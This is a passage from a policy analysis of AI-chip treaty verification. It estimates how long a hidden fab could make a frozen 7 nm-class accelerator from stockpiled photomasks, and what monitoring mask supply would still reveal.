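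However, Huali is only an approximate model for a hidden copy. Reuters could not determine how Huali had acquired the technology or whose machines it was using, and nobody has reported that it tried to match SMIC's fab exactly. Huali was also preparing to make new chips, and one source told Reuters that the Chinese GPU designer Biren was using the line for tape-out.

The maker of a 7 nm programmable chip first taped it out using only immersion masks. Once the yield was decent, it made EUV masks for some layers, each replacing three immersion masks. It then split batches between the two versions of the process and compared the finished chips. After a few rounds of adjustment, the EUV version had better performance and yield.

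If the chip used four or five EUV masks, as TSMC's N7+ does, the change removed 12 to 15 immersion masks and kept the rest of the set. A hidden fab without EUV machines that copied a chip from a declared fab with them would have to do the reverse, replacing those four or five masks with 12 to 15 immersion masks and adjusting the process around them. But in this example the immersion version already worked at a decent yield. The company changed it to get something better, and a state content with the first version could have stopped changing the masks at that point.

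### What SMIC's process generations show

SMIC has introduced a new 7 nm-class process roughly every two years. It was shipping N+1 chips by 2022, N+2 chips by late 2023 and N+3 chips around the end of 2025. Measurements by STEEL Team and colleagues show how much changed from N+2 to N+3. Most of the N+2 dimensions in the table come from the percentage reductions they report.

| Dimension | N+2 | N+3 |
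|---|---|---|
| Spacing of transistor gates | About 63 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a standard cell, the basic logic block | 252 nm | 228 nm |
| Line spacing, lowest wiring level | About 40 nm | 32.5 nm |
| Line spacing, second level | About 42 nm | 38 nm |
| Line spacing, third level | About 42 nm | 40 nm |
| Line spacing, fourth level | 44 nm | 44 nm |
| Line spacing, top two levels | 1,920 and 4,600 nm | 1,920 and 4,600 nm |

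A chip that moved from N+2 to N+3 would need an entirely new mask set. Even where the spacing stayed the same, the wires would have to connect to smaller cells in different places. One of the processor cores in Huawei's phone chip kept almost the same architecture but shrank by about 22%, mostly because of the new process.

But a state can keep an old process running after its successor arrives. Huawei used N+2 for three successive phone chips, and SMIC was still licensing the process to another company in 2026. N+2 has therefore been usable for more than two years, and an accelerator made on it could have kept the same masks throughout if SMIC made no process changes that affected them.

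Teardowns of different chips cannot show whether SMIC has held a 7 nm-class design fixed. An analyst could learn more by comparing several copies of one chip made at different dates. Many dies carry a small revision mark for each layer, so a changed mark would reveal a changed mask. If the marks stayed the same for two years, that would be direct evidence that SMIC can hold such a design fixed.

The benefit of moving to a newer process may also be shrinking. STEEL Team and colleagues estimate that a future N+4 process would fit about a fifth more transistors into the same area than N+3, and they expect it to be harder to develop than N+3 was. N+4 would also need quadruple patterning on the third wiring level. *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, by the patents blogger chentfred, describes an application that SMIC first filed in October 2024 for lines 24 nm apart, which would take up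 to five masks for a single layer. If each generation needs more masks and brings a smaller gain, a state gives up less by staying with an old one. Huawei also plans to increase density by stacking layers of logic, but that would require a new chip design and new masks.

### Looking for the burst of masks before the freeze

These stages give a rough count of the masks a fab would order before it stops changing them. The table assumes an 85-mask DUV set and a duplicate set for safety.

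| Route to a frozen design | Test masks | First set | Corrections | Duplicate set | Total | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New process and new chip | 125 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 380 | About 2 years |
| Existing chip, different machines | 40 | 85 | 34 | 85 | 244 | 1 to 2 years |
| Exact copy of a declared fab and its chip | 0 | 85 | 0 | 85 | 170 | Months, once the fab runs |

For a new process, the test masks include a complete 85-mask set for a test chip, and the set is then corrected twice, with half the masks replaced each time. For an existing chip on different machines, the fab refits its models and remakes the 34 demanding masks once. These numbers are guesses, and a troubled process could easily need several times as many masks. A fab that copied a chip but used different resist or etching would fall between the last two rows.

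The burst of 380 masks is small by industry standards, only 2% of the roughly 17,000 held by a foundry with 200 designs. The kind of order is better evidence than the number of masks. A test mask for a 7 nm-class process looks nothing like a product mask, and few organizations have a reason to order one. Repeated orders for new versions of the same demanding layers, a few months apart, are another sign that somebody is correcting a chip or process. An analyst would look for such orders from buyers with no declared development program, though people outside the mask shop may not be able to see them.

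When mask orders for a chip stop, the analyst also needs to check whether the chip is still in production. A company normally stops ordering masks because it has replaced the product or no longer sells it. If chips with recent manufacturing dates keep appearing, the maker has frozen the design.

A state could hide most of this evidence by correcting the chip in a declared fab, where every test mask and revised set would have a legitimate explanation. Licensing would hide it further, because a second company setting up N+2 or N+3 would place the same kinds of orders as a hidden fab. The only excess would be the hidden fab's own masks, at most 170.

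Even that excess is hard to prove. A declared fab processing 240,000 wafers a year needs three to five copies of each demanding mask if each copy lasts 50,000 to 100,000 wafers, so an analyst cannot tell two additional copies from ordinary replacements. The less demanding masks are a better check, because they wear out more slowly and a declared fab has little reason to order more than two copies of each.

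The route also determines the earliest date the freeze could begin. For a fab developing its own process, the analyst can add about two years to the date of the first test masks. For an exact copy, the earliest date is that of the last mask revision at the declared fab, which may have come before construction of the hidden fab began.

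## Estimating what an unchanged accelerator is worth after several years

A fab that stops changing its masks keeps making the same chip while other companies release faster ones. If the chip matches the best available when the fab freezes the design, recent trends would leave it with about 40% of a new chip's speed after three years, 21% after five and 9% after eight. A company that rents out computing power in an open market could not stay competitive for long with such a chip. The lag matters much less to a state that wants to exceed a treaty limit, because the limit does not rise as chips improve.

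### How fast new chips improve

Most public figures on AI hardware come from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps databases of chips and data centers. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* found that speed in 16-bit arithmetic has grown 36% a year. Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that computing per watt has grown 40% a year. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* covers 24 accelerators sold from 2023 to 2025 and estimates that a dollar bought 49% more computing each year (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%).

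If a quantity grows at a yearly rate g, new chips lead a frozen design after t years by a factor of

lead = (1 + g)ᵗ

| Quantity | Growth per year | Lead after 3 years | After 5 years | After 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of a chip | 36% | 2.5 | 4.7 | 12 |
| Computing per watt | 40% | 2.7 | 5.4 | 15 |
| Computing per dollar | 49% | 3.3 | 7.3 | 24 |
| Computing per dollar, range | 36% to 66% | 2.5 to 4.6 | 4.7 to 13 | 12 to 58 |

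Figures for computing per dollar are the least useful ones for judging a frozen design. Nvidia's prices include a large profit, which a state making its own chips does not pay. Epoch AI estimates that Google gets almost six times as much computing per dollar from one of its own chips as a buyer gets from Nvidia's H100, partly because Google pays close to the manufacturing cost. An old design also gets cheaper. The H100's price fell from about $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025.

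Progress also comes in jumps. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. A state that froze its design just before such a jump would fall as far behind in one year as it would in about 1.7 years at the trend rate.

The table also assumes the chip starts level with the best, but a state without EUV machines would start well behind. In a 2026 report on Huawei, Epoch AI puts the Ascend 950, the company's newest accelerator, at about half the speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is already about seven times as fast as the 950 on paper, and Epoch AI expects the gap to reach 17.5 times by next year.

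Even so, slower chips explain little of the gap that would open between such a state and the leading AI companies. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computing that goes into the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 125-fold in three years. Faster chips account for a factor of about 2.5. The remaining factor of 50 comes from using more chips and running them for longer, and a fab with constant output would not match that growth even if it updated its design every year.

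### How long old designs stay in use

Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020. Buyers still spent about $2.5 billion on A100s in 2023, by Epoch AI's estimate, although an H100 gave them about a quarter more computing per dollar.

How long an A100 keeps running after that depends on its rental price. A customer will pay no more for an hour on an A100 than the same work would cost on a newer chip, so the price falls as chips improve. The owner still gains by running it as long as the rent covers electricity and upkeep. I assume that an A100 rents for $1 an hour, toward the low end of what cloud companies advertised in 2025, and draws 0.8 kW including its share of the server. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs 8 cents an hour. If the rent fell in line with the 49% trend, it would take about six years to reach 8 cents, when the chip would be eleven years old. I treat this as an upper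 limit because it ignores repairs and cooling, and because an owner who is short of power would sooner give it to newer chips.

Huawei has reused a die design in a later accelerator, though its product names are a poor guide to which accelerators share a die. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* reports that the compute die of the original Ascend 910 has 32 processor cores, while the 910B's die has fewer and differs in other ways. Huawei therefore needed new masks for the 910B. It did not need a new processor design for the 910C, which combines two 910B dies in one package, according to a press report reposted on SemiWiki. That doubled the computing power of each accelerator.

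Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and expects 430,000 more 910Cs in 2026. With two dies in each 910C, that comes to about 2.4 million dies of one design in a little over two years. Huawei is still making the 910C partly because its remaining stacks of Samsung HBM fit that chip but not the version of the 950 that uses HBM.

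The older chips are still going into new buildings. Epoch AI estimates in *Huawei Horinger* that a data center in Inner Mongolia runs on 910Bs and 910Cs. One building began operating in June 2025, and two more followed in May and August 2026. Together they have the computing power of about 81,000 H100s.

### The TSMC dies in Huawei's accelerators

Many of those dies came from TSMC, not a Chinese fab. US sanctions bar TSMC from making chips for Huawei, so Huawei ordered through other companies, including the chip designer Sophgo. In October 2024, Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported that TechInsights had taken apart one of Huawei's best accelerators and found a 910B die from TSMC. TSMC stopped shipping to those companies and began an internal investigation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910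 AI chips from TSMC*.

Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies. The report on SemiWiki cites Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who estimated that Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through Sophgo and got around 2.9 million dies from them. Notebookcheck describes this as enough for nearly three million Ascend chips, but each 910C uses two dies, so they would make fewer than 1.5 million 910Cs.

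One copy of each mask could probably have printed all 2.9 million dies. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 80 dies of the 910B's size, roughly 665 mm², so production would have taken 36,000 wafers if every die worked and about 60,000 if 60% did. Both are below the 100,000 wafers estimated earlier for the life of a demanding DUV mask.

Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, judged the volume of TSMC dies fairly low compared with what SMIC was making for Huawei. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole*, say that most of the 800,000 or so Ascends that Huawei reportedly shipped in 2025 used stockpiled TSMC wafers. Their account is more convincing, since it came later and Patel had by then raised his estimate. The 2.4 million dies that Huawei needed would also nearly match the number TSMC reportedly supplied.

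Fedasiuk and Torres expect the stock of dies to run out in 2026. TSMC's shipments ended in late 2024, so Huawei would get about two years of production from a single purchase. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025) adds that Huawei had stored enough HBM for more than a year. A mask set in the state's own fab could have kept printing dies after the stock ran out.

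In this case, the accounts credit the discovery to a teardown and to TSMC. None of them mentions a suspicious mask order, although TSMC presumably made the masks for this die in its own shop. TechInsights (2025) later analyzed the 910C. A teardown is possible only if someone outside the state can get hold of an accelerator, which might never happen if the state kept them all in its own data centers.

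### What ages a chip besides its speed

An accelerator can be fast on paper and spend much of its time waiting. A rough formula separates the parts:

useful computing power = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of the time they are busy

Memory speed often limits how much of its arithmetic capacity a chip can use. To produce text, an accelerator must reread a model's parameters from memory for each new word or part of a word. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article by the venture capital firm Wing, estimates that a chip serving few users does only one or two calculations per byte it reads, although it is designed for two or three hundred. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. From Nvidia's A100 to its 2026 Rubin chip, low-precision arithmetic became at least 56 times as fast, while bandwidth became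 11 times as high.

An old design therefore falls less far behind on work that depends on bandwidth. Epoch AI calculates that the HBM version of the Ascend 950, if it costs $20,000, offers as much bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's $40,000 B300, even though the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. But evidence on AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, points the other way. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Newer machines combine memory, links and arithmetic in ways that suit this work, so the speed figures above may overstate how well an old chip runs agents.

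A model has to fit in memory, though engineers can store its parameters in fewer bits or spread them over more chips. A maker can sometimes change the memory without redesigning the processor. Huawei's 950 comes in two versions with the same compute die, one with 128 GB of memory and 1.6 TB per second of bandwidth, the other with 144 GB and 4 TB per second. A frozen design still depends on somebody continuing to make compatible memory.

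The links between chips matter more as a state uses more chips to make up for slow ones. Chips working on one model exchange results constantly and wait if the exchange is slow. The 910C can send 0.4 TB per second to its neighbors, compared with 0.9 for Blackwell and 1.8 for Rubin. Huawei compensates by joining 384 chips in one fast network, while Nvidia's racks join 72, and it plans to join 8,192. Epoch AI points out that Huawei cannot connect all 8,192 at full speed, so performance will depend on keeping most of the traffic between nearby chips.

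A chip loses value more abruptly when AI developers move to number formats it doesn't support. Developers have been moving to formats with fewer bits as new hardware supports them, according to Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Hardware*. The H100 does 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 1,979 trillion in 8-bit. The 910C has no native support for the 8-bit floating-point format, so it falls behind by a further factor of two on work that uses it. Epoch AI found that new formats took three to four years to spread widely in the past, so a chip frozen with current formats would lose little from format changes during that period.

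Power use is the easiest weakness to quantify. Horinger's servers draw 170 MW, or 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent, while Nvidia's own eight-chip H100 server needs about 1.3 kW per chip at full load. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for Horinger's servers would cost about $90 million a year, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of $6.4 billion for building the site. The electricity bill alone would not persuade a state to switch off such chips, but a power shortage might, because after eight years a new chip would do the same work on about a fifteenth of the electricity.

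| Weakness of an old chip | What better software can do | What more chips can do |
|---|---|---|
| Slow arithmetic | Reduce the calculations a task needs | Make up for it if the task divides well |
| Little memory | Store parameters in fewer bits | Spread the model over more chips |
| Low memory bandwidth | Handle many users' requests together | Raise total output, but do less for the speed of one answer |
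| Slow links | Keep traffic between nearby chips | Make it worse, by adding traffic |
| Missing number formats | Save memory, but not speed up the arithmetic | Make up for it, with more power |
| High power use | Reduce the calculations a task needs | Nothing |

The lack of good software is an obstacle for a state that makes its own chips. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek failed to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI still expects, in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, that Chinese developers could train on weaker domestic chips at a higher cost when Western ones are hard to get.

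Software for an unchanged chip can also improve for years. On identical Nvidia racks, one program for running models produced almost five times as much text per chip as another.

### Measuring against the frontier or against a limit

An agreement on AI chips would probably set its limits in computing power, either in total or for a single training run. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. If an agreement allowed a state 100,000 H100-equivalents, Huawei's output in that one year would still be almost nine times the limit.

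A total also hides much of the cost of freezing, because chips add up from year to year. Consider two fabs that make equal numbers of chips, one with a frozen design and the other with a design that gets 36% faster every year. If all the chips keep working, the frozen fab will have produced this much of the other's total:

| Years of production | Speed of the frozen chip against a new one | Frozen fab's total against the updated fab's |
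|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 71% |
| 5 | 21% | 49% |
| 8 | 9% | 27% |

Even this overstates the loss for a state without EUV machines. Such a state can print only so many wafers, so it cares more about computing per wafer than computing per package. Huawei plans to quadruple its accelerators' performance between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, which it expects to ship in late 2028. But SMIC's N+4 process would bring only the small gain in density noted earlier, and Epoch AI attributes most of the planned improvement to larger dies and more dies per package, which use more silicon. A fab that kept the older die would get nearly as much computing from each wafer, apart from what a better architecture adds.

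An agreement would also slow the improvement of new chips. If restrictions on chip research cut yearly gains in speed from 36% to 10%, new chips would be only 1.6 times as fast as the frozen one after five years, and 2.1 times after eight. If development stopped altogether, the frozen chip would never fall behind. The limits on research into better AI chips that Scher proposes would therefore have the side effect of keeping an old design competitive for longer.

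The hidden fab's share of computing power also depends on whether other countries keep making AI chips. The total computing power of AI chips sold per quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year. If that continued without an agreement, the share of new computing power coming from a fab with constant output would fall to about a hundredth of its starting level in five years. If other countries stopped making AI chips, the hidden fab's share of the world's stock would rise as other countries' existing chips wore out.

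Limits on single training runs lead to much the same answer. A run of 10²⁵ operations, somewhat below public estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4, would take 10,000 H100-equivalents about a month at 35% of their rated speed. If its chips were half as fast as an H100, the state would need 20,000 of them to finish in the same time, however fast the newest chips had become.

A frozen design could lose its value if the limit rose along with the frontier. An agreement that let declared stocks grow 2.5-fold a year would soon leave a small hidden fab unable to add anything significant. Under a fixed limit, better software makes old chips more valuable. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, meaning that the same test score takes a third of the computing. Some of that gain depends on features of new chips, and an agreement might restrict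 the research behind it. But if old chips gained only half as much, 1.5-fold a year, each could do more than three times as much useful work after three years as when the fab froze the design.

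## Calculating how long a stockpile of masks would last

Two copies of every mask would keep a small fab running for about eight years, if it prints 2,000 wafers a month and each demanding mask lasts 100,000 wafers. A fab five times as large would use up the same stock in 20 months. Both numbers come from one division:

running time = copies of each mask × wafer life ÷ wafers per month

The formula uses the wafer life of the demanding masks, about 34 of the 85 in a DUV-only 7 nm set, because the easy masks wear far more slowly and the fab has to stop when it runs out of masks for any one layer. A demanding DUV mask probably lasts 30,000 to 300,000 wafers and an EUV mask 40,000 to 200,000. The best single guess for both is 100,000.

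### A small fab without EUV machines

A fab that prints 2,000 wafers a month is small even by Chinese standards. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) puts SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, which it calls a conservative estimate. A 2,000-wafer fab would add about 3% to the 2026 figure. At the speed Kasprowicz assumes, one immersion machine could print all 34 demanding layers for this fab in less than half its working time.

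The fab could still make a large number of AI chips. It prints 24,000 wafers a year, and each has room for about 64 dies of 800 mm². At an assumed yield of 50%, that makes about 770,000 good dies a year. Huawei gets about half the speed of an H100 from the two 400 mm² dies in an Ascend 950. If the hidden fab got the same speed from the same area of silicon, it would make about 385,000 H100-equivalents a year, nearly four times the limit of 100,000 used as an example earlier.

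| Wafer life of a demanding mask | One copy lasts | Two copies last | Masks needed for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1.3 years | 2.5 years | 374 |
| 100,000 | 4.2 years | 8.3 years | 204 |
| 200,000 | 8.3 years | 17 years | 170 |
| 300,000 | 12.5 years | 25 years | 170 |

The last column includes at least two copies of every mask, and more of the demanding ones where two copies cannot print 240,000 wafers.

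A shortage of memory could make the masks last even longer by limiting how many dies the fab could use. According to Patel and colleagues, China had obtained 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. That is eight stacks for each 910C, or four for each processor die. At the same ratio, 770,000 dies would need about 3 million stacks a year, but they expected China's main memory maker, CXMT, to produce only about 2 million in 2026. With all of CXMT's stacks, a fab could use about 500,000 dies a year. It would need to print only 1,300 wafers a month, so a set of masks that can print 100,000 wafers would last more than six years.

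### A larger fab

At 10,000 wafers a month, or 120,000 a year, a single mask set lasts for years only if its masks' lifetimes are near the top of the range.

| Mask | Wafer life | One copy lasts | Copies needed for five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV, low estimate | 30,000 | 3 months | 20 |
| EUV, low estimate | 40,000 | 4 months | 15 |
| Either, best guess | 100,000 | 10 months | 6 |
| EUV, high estimate | 200,000 | 20 months | 3 |
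| DUV, high estimate | 300,000 | 30 months | 2 |

A DUV mask that could print a million wafers would last eight years in this fab, but the million-wafer figure depends on the doubtful claim that DUV masks last five times as long as EUV masks.

A state with EUV machines would need a stock of the masks that wear out soonest. If the mask set includes 12 EUV masks, five years of production would take 72 EUV masks at the best guess, with a range of 36 to 180. At Kasprowicz's price of $500,000 each, 72 masks would cost $36 million. A fab using only DUV would need about 300 masks in total for the same five years, with a range of 170 to 780.

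A fab might need to stockpile more EUV pellicles than masks. According to a report relayed by SemiWiki, TSMC was reluctant to use pellicles because each cost over $10,000 and lasted only three or four days. If that means days of continuous use at 1,400 wafers a day, a pellicle lasts 4,200 to 5,600 wafers, which is consistent with Russell's figure of under 10,000 for nanotube membranes. The 12 EUV layers would then use 260 to 340 pellicles a year, or at least 1,300 in five years. Longer-lasting membranes would reduce that number, and a fab could run without pellicles if it cleaned its masks more often.

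### Why a small fab gains the most

Masks wear with each wafer they print, so a mask set can print a roughly fixed number of chips, and a larger fab wears out the set faster. At 100,000 wafers per mask, 64 dies per wafer and a 50% yield, one set can print 3.2 million good dies. Based on the Ascend 950 comparison, that is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

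Chen concludes that a fab would have to replace an EUV mask twice a year, but he assumes that a machine prints about 1,400 wafers a day with one mask. A mask with the same 200,000-wafer life lasts 20 months at 10,000 wafers a month, and more than eight years at 2,000 a month.

The formula also gives the largest fab that could run for five years on two copies of each mask. The limit is 1,000 wafers a month if the demanding masks last 30,000 wafers, about 3,300 if they last 100,000, and 10,000 if they last 300,000. Huali's plan for a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026 is close to the middle value. A much smaller fab might never need to order a replacement while the design was worth making.

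### When the calendar matters more than the wafer count

A small fab can run this long only if its masks do not age in storage. At 2,000 wafers a month, an immersion machine uses each mask for about nine hours a month. The mask spends the rest of the time in a pod, where haze can keep growing after exposure to light.

Poor storage would therefore limit the mask's life regardless of how many wafers it printed. According to Kishkovich and colleagues, about 40 days of unprotected storage lets in enough sulfur dioxide to form haze. A mask that can be cleaned ten times would last eleven such periods, or a little over 14 months. In that time the small fab would print only 29,000 wafers with it. A fab printing 10,000 wafers a month would reach 100,000 wafers with the same mask in ten months, before the storage limit applied.

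At 2,000 wafers a month, a fab has to leave a mask for about four and a half months between cleans to get 100,000 wafers from it, and more than 13 months to get 300,000. The large wafer counts from memory fabs don't prove that a mask can go that long without cleaning. An immersion machine could print 300,000 wafers with one mask in about eight weeks if it did nothing else, so those masks may have spent much less time in storage than a small fab's masks would. Continuous dry storage might make such long intervals feasible, especially if the mask spends little time between storage and the machine, as Kishkovich and colleagues recommend. That would be easier for a fab with one or two machines and few mask movements than for a large one.

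EUV masks also have a calendar limit. Preil and Westphal (2019), in *Open issues in mask technology as EUV enters high volume manufacturing*, expected that how often a fab must recheck a mask would depend on the number of wafers exposed, the number of times the mask is loaded into the machine, and the time it spends in storage between loadings. Wafers usually travel in batches of 25. Over 100,000 wafers, a small fab would load the mask 4,000 times if it loaded it separately for each batch, or 1,000 times if it ran four batches in a row. Carbon and ruthenium oxide also grow back on an EUV mask stored outside a vacuum, and keep building up for more than a month. The first exposures after storage gradually remove these layers, and the printed line widths drift slightly during the process.

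### Sizing the spares

Accidents also accumulate over time, even when masks are used lightly. TSMC's *Mask Services* describes regular checks for static discharge, scratches, particles, ageing and problems with pellicle frames. A small fab therefore needs spares for such accidents even though its masks wear slowly.

The chance that a fab loses every copy of at least one mask is

chance of a stoppage = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴹ

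where p is the chance of losing any one mask during the whole period, n is the number of copies and M is the number of different masks. Actual loss rates are not public, so the table uses yearly rates of 1% and 0.1% for an 85-mask set, and assumes that the fab gets no replacements.

| Copies of each mask | Masks held | 1% a year, five years | 1% a year, ten years | 0.1% a year, five years | 0.1% a year, ten years |
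|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 85 | 99% | Over 99% | 35% | 57% |
| Two | 170 | 18% | 54% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Three | 255 | 1% | 7% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

Two copies are enough if accidents are rare, but a fab planning to run for ten years without a mask shop would want a third if accidents are common. That would increase its stock by half, to 255 masks, still far fewer than the 17,000 held by a foundry with 200 designs.

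These odds are too optimistic where one event can destroy several copies, such as a storeroom fire or a cleaning recipe that damages every mask it is used on. Using the copies in turn also exposes them all to the same wear. The GlobalFoundries system that Kyaw and colleagues describe assigns each copy to half of the machines, so both would age at about the same rate. A fab with a single immersion machine gains nothing from using two copies in parallel and could leave the second one unexposed, which also protects it from haze.

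EUV masks need duplicates even without accidents. Masks without a pellicle often leave the machine for cleaning. The fab also has to hold wafers back while it checks the mask, which affects products made in low or medium volumes most, according to slides from the EUVL Workshop (2018). In the larger fab, twelve EUV masks that each need cleaning every 20,000 wafers would need 72 cleans a year. If each clean took a mask out of use for two days, some layer could be waiting for its mask on up to 144 days a year.

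### Which assumption moves the answer most

The table starts from the small DUV fab with two copies of each mask, which runs for 8.3 years, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Starting value | Values tried | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer life of demanding masks | 100,000 | 30,000 to 300,000 | 2.5 to 25 years |
| Wafers per month | 2,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 | 8.3 to 1.7 years |
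| Copies of each mask | Two | One to four | 4.2 to 17 years |
| Storage time before haze | No limit | 40 days | 2.4 years |
| Masks lost to accidents each year | None | 0.1% to 1% | 8.3 years, with a 0.6% to 42% chance of stopping sooner |
| Masks in the set | 85 | 85 to 110 | 8.3 years |
| Yield | 50% | 30% to 70% | 8.3 years |

Wafer life changes the result tenfold, more than any other assumption. An outside analyst also has little chance of measuring it, because it depends on the humidity inside the fab's lithography machines and on how much the fab lets its line widths drift. The size of the fab changes the result fivefold and is easier to estimate. Across the full range of both assumptions, the stockpile would last from six months, for a large fab with short-lived masks, to 25 years, for a small fab with long-lived masks.

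The size of the mask set barely affects how long a stockpile lasts. Aki Fujimura, head of the mask software company D2S, says in Semiconductor Engineering's panel on mask economics that some sets had grown to over 100 masks before EUV. A set of 110 would require 50 more plates for a full duplicate stock, but each plate would last just as long.

If the fab prints wafers at a constant rate, yield changes the number of chips but not how long the stockpile lasts. If the state instead wants chips at a constant rate, a yield of 30% shortens that time from 8.3 years to five, because the fab must print more wafers, and a yield of 70% lengthens it to nearly 12.

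Die size matters in the same way. Epoch AI thinks Huawei cut its Ascend dies from about 665 mm² to 400 mm² to improve yield, since a large die is more likely to contain a defect. If random defects leave half of all 800 mm² dies working, they leave about 71% of 400 mm² dies working. Smaller dies also lose less silicon at the edge of the wafer, so in total the fab would get nearly 60% more usable silicon from the same masks.

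### Stockpiling masks, blanks or dies

A state could also stockpile mask blanks, or print the dies in advance and store those. Each kind of stockpile allows something different later.

| Stockpile | What the holder can do later | What the holder still needs | What ends its usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished masks | Print one design for as long as the masks last | A fab running the same process, wafers, resist, memory, packaging | Wear, accidents, or a change in the process |
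| Mask blanks | Replace a lost mask, correct the chip or make a new one | A mask shop and design data, as well as everything above | Ageing of the blanks, or loss of the mask shop |
| Finished dies | Assemble accelerators without a fab | Memory, interposers and packaging | Using up the last die |

Finished masks give the holder the most chips per item but tie it to one process. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC made the processor die for Huawei's original Ascend 910 until September 2020, and US sanctions then forced Huawei to redesign the die for SMIC's process. Stockpiled TSMC masks would not have helped at SMIC. A hidden fab might have a similar problem if it had to change its resist or lithography machines.

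Blanks are more flexible than finished masks because the holder can turn them into whatever masks it needs. Insuring against losses also takes fewer blanks than duplicate masks. A fab that loses 1% of its 85 masks a year would lose about eight or nine in ten years, and 16 blanks of the right types would have a 99% chance of covering those losses. Duplicating the whole set would take 85 plates.

But blanks are of little use without a mask shop. *Semiconductor Technology from A to Z* explains that a single electron beam would take too long to write a high-resolution mask, so modern mask writers use several hundred thousand beams at once and need a few hours per mask. Harry Levinson says in Semiconductor Engineering's 2025 panel that many tools for making the easier masks used in older processes are reaching the end of their lives, and that a replacement can cost $20 million. Blanks also usually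 come already coated with resist, which probably ages within months, so the holder may have to recoat old ones.

A state that stockpiled blanks instead of finished masks could also switch to another design if the frozen chip turned out to have a serious flaw or became too slow to be worth making. A verifier who finds a large stock of blanks therefore can't assume that the state intends to keep making one chip.

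A state that stockpiled finished dies would not need a fab later, but it would have to print them all before production stopped. One mask set can yield 3.2 million good dies, and printing that many would take 100,000 wafers and more than four years at the small fab.

Huawei's stock of TSMC dies shows how quickly such a reserve runs down. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship 805,000 accelerators in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. All 805,000 would need about 1.46 million dies, half of the 2.9 million Huawei had reportedly bought. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the reserve to run out within nine months.

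Dies can also pile up without becoming accelerators. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but they thought Huawei would not have enough memory to finish them all. The unfinished dies would still be useful if memory arrived later, so counting only completed accelerators could miss a large amount of future computing power.

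## Judging what mask monitoring would still catch

Monitoring mask supply would catch a fab that is still changing its chip design far more easily than one that has stopped. A state developing its own process might order about 380 masks before freezing the design, and a small fab might order none for eight years afterward. Counting the masks inside declared fabs avoids this problem, but it can't find masks kept elsewhere or measure how many wafers a declared mask has printed.

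The table lists what a verifier could expect to see of a fab with one frozen 7 nm-class design and no EUV machines. It assumes that a demanding mask lasts 100,000 wafers. A small fab prints 2,000 wafers a month and a larger one 10,000.

| What the verifier watches | Before the freeze | Steady running | When masks wear out | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments of blanks | About 200 advanced blanks in two years | Nothing | 8 advanced blanks a year on average (small fab) or 41 (larger) | Many |
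| Output of mask writers | The same layers written again and again | Nothing | A few old layers written again | Some |
| Trade in finished masks | Sets from independent shops only | Nothing | Occasional single masks | Many |
| Upkeep supplies | Very little | 40 to 100 pellicles a year (small fab) | The same | Many |
| Stock accounting | Every new mask at a declared fab | Every declared mask | Each replacement and each retired mask | Few |

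False alarms matter more after the freeze than before it. Suppose a country's chip designers order 100 sets of 7 nm-class masks a year, and bad paperwork makes 5% of the orders hard to match to a declared product, so the verifier gets five false alarms a year. While a hidden fab is correcting its chip, a few real signals appear among them. After the freeze, the verifier still gets five alarms a year, but all of them are false.

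Checking five alarms is feasible. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, carried out 2,900 field inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, according to Baker. But inspectors would find nothing year after year whether or not a hidden fab existed.

### Blanks and the machines that write on them

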